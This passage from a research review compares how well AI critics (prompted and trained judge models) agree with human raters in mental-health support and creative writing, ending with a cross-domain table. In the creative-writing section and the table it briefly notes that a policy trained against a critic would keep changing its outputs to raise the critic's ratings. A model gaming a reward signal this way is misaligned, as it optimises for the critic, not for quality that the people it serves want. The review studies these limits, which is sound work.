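Experts may not be the right people to match. For six of nine attributes in one dataset, crowd workers came closer than experts to the ratings of the people who had received the support. The median kappa was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers and recipients may both rate generously out of politeness. A message might also comfort someone without meeting an expert's definition of empathy.

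In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had four prompted models and three people with psychiatric training rate ten responses to each of 1,000 messages about mental health. The consistency ICC between each model and the humans was 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance and informativeness, but only 0.26 to 0.73 for safety and relevance. The models also rated empathy higher than the humans did, by up to 0.82 points out of 5.

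These figures describe how well the critics compared whole systems, because Badawi and colleagues first averaged each system's scores over the 1,000 conversations, which removed most of the noise. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest consistency for guidance, 0.95, but its mean squared error was 1.11, so it typically missed the human score for an individual response by about a point. A developer could use it to choose between chatbots, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular reply gave good advice.

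The low figures for safety may partly reflect how similar the systems were. Their average human scores for safety ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, and reliability falls when scores vary less. The low figures are still a concern for anyone who wants to use these critics as a safeguard, because a system that averages 4.9 for safety can occasionally give a dangerous reply.

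### Creative writing

Experts may agree about the quality of fiction more than one would expect, given how subjective taste in it seems. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile as evidence that expert readers agree closely when they rank stories and poems. Its own gold labels come from a much less select group, the readers of a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one.

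Upvotes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues tried to remove some of the other influences. They required a clear difference in votes and used only pairs in which the newer story won, so that the winner hadn't had more time to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. When they skipped this last step, the critic they trained usually preferred the longer story.

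The critics were trained on about 44,000 pairs by supervised fine-tuning, not RL. The best agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted model. Training a critic to write out its reasoning first, by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, lowered agreement to 72%.

This differs from the results for JudgeLRM and Think-J, where reasoning seemed to help. Perhaps GPT-4.1's explanations didn't describe what made readers vote for a story. The result doesn't show that reasoning would hurt an RL-trained critic's performance, because such a critic can find its own reasons.

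The trained critics did much less well on new stories. Fein and colleagues had two GPT models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of their critics picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the critic's best pick to its worst only 56.4% of the time. This is disappointing, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. Some of the drop may come from the change of readers, or from the stories being more alike than those on Reddit. But a critic that supplies rewards has to judge stories like these, written by a model for the same prompt, and the policy being trained would keep changing its stories to raise the critic's ratings.

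### Comparing the domains

Researchers haven't tested the same kinds of critic in each domain, so the domains differ in more than the three conditions. The prompted models' leniency towards AI counsellors, for example, doesn't show that an RL-trained critic would be lenient too. On essays and papers, training corrected much of the prompted models' error in severity, and it might do the same for counselling if developers had enough expert ratings. They would need several ratings of each session to get a stable training target, because each expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.20.

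Some domains also have right answers for only some of their questions. In moral argument, training made a model's choices more stable but less accurate. That domain includes fables, which have an accepted moral, and dilemmas, many of which have no accepted answer. Similarly, software can check the citations in a review of a scientific paper, but not the reviewer's opinions about the paper's importance.

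| Domain | Can anyone check the answer? | Do qualified people agree? | Can those rated adapt? | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science questions | Often | Usually, once someone points out the error | Yes, but a thorough check leaves little to exploit | RL-trained: large gains |
| Essays | No | Closely, after training | Yes, by practising on the critic | RL-trained: close to a human rater on familiar questions. Prompted: much weaker |
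| Peer review | Only in part | Weakly | Yes, by revising drafts for the critic | RL-trained: better ranking and citations, unclear gains in overall quality |
| Counselling and empathy | No | Well on visible behaviour, poorly on some other skills | Yes, if the ratings train a chatbot | Prompted only: good on some attributes, too generous on others |
| Creative writing | No | Perhaps closely among experts | Yes, if the ratings train a writer | Fine-tuned: 78% agreement on Reddit stories, 56% on new ones |
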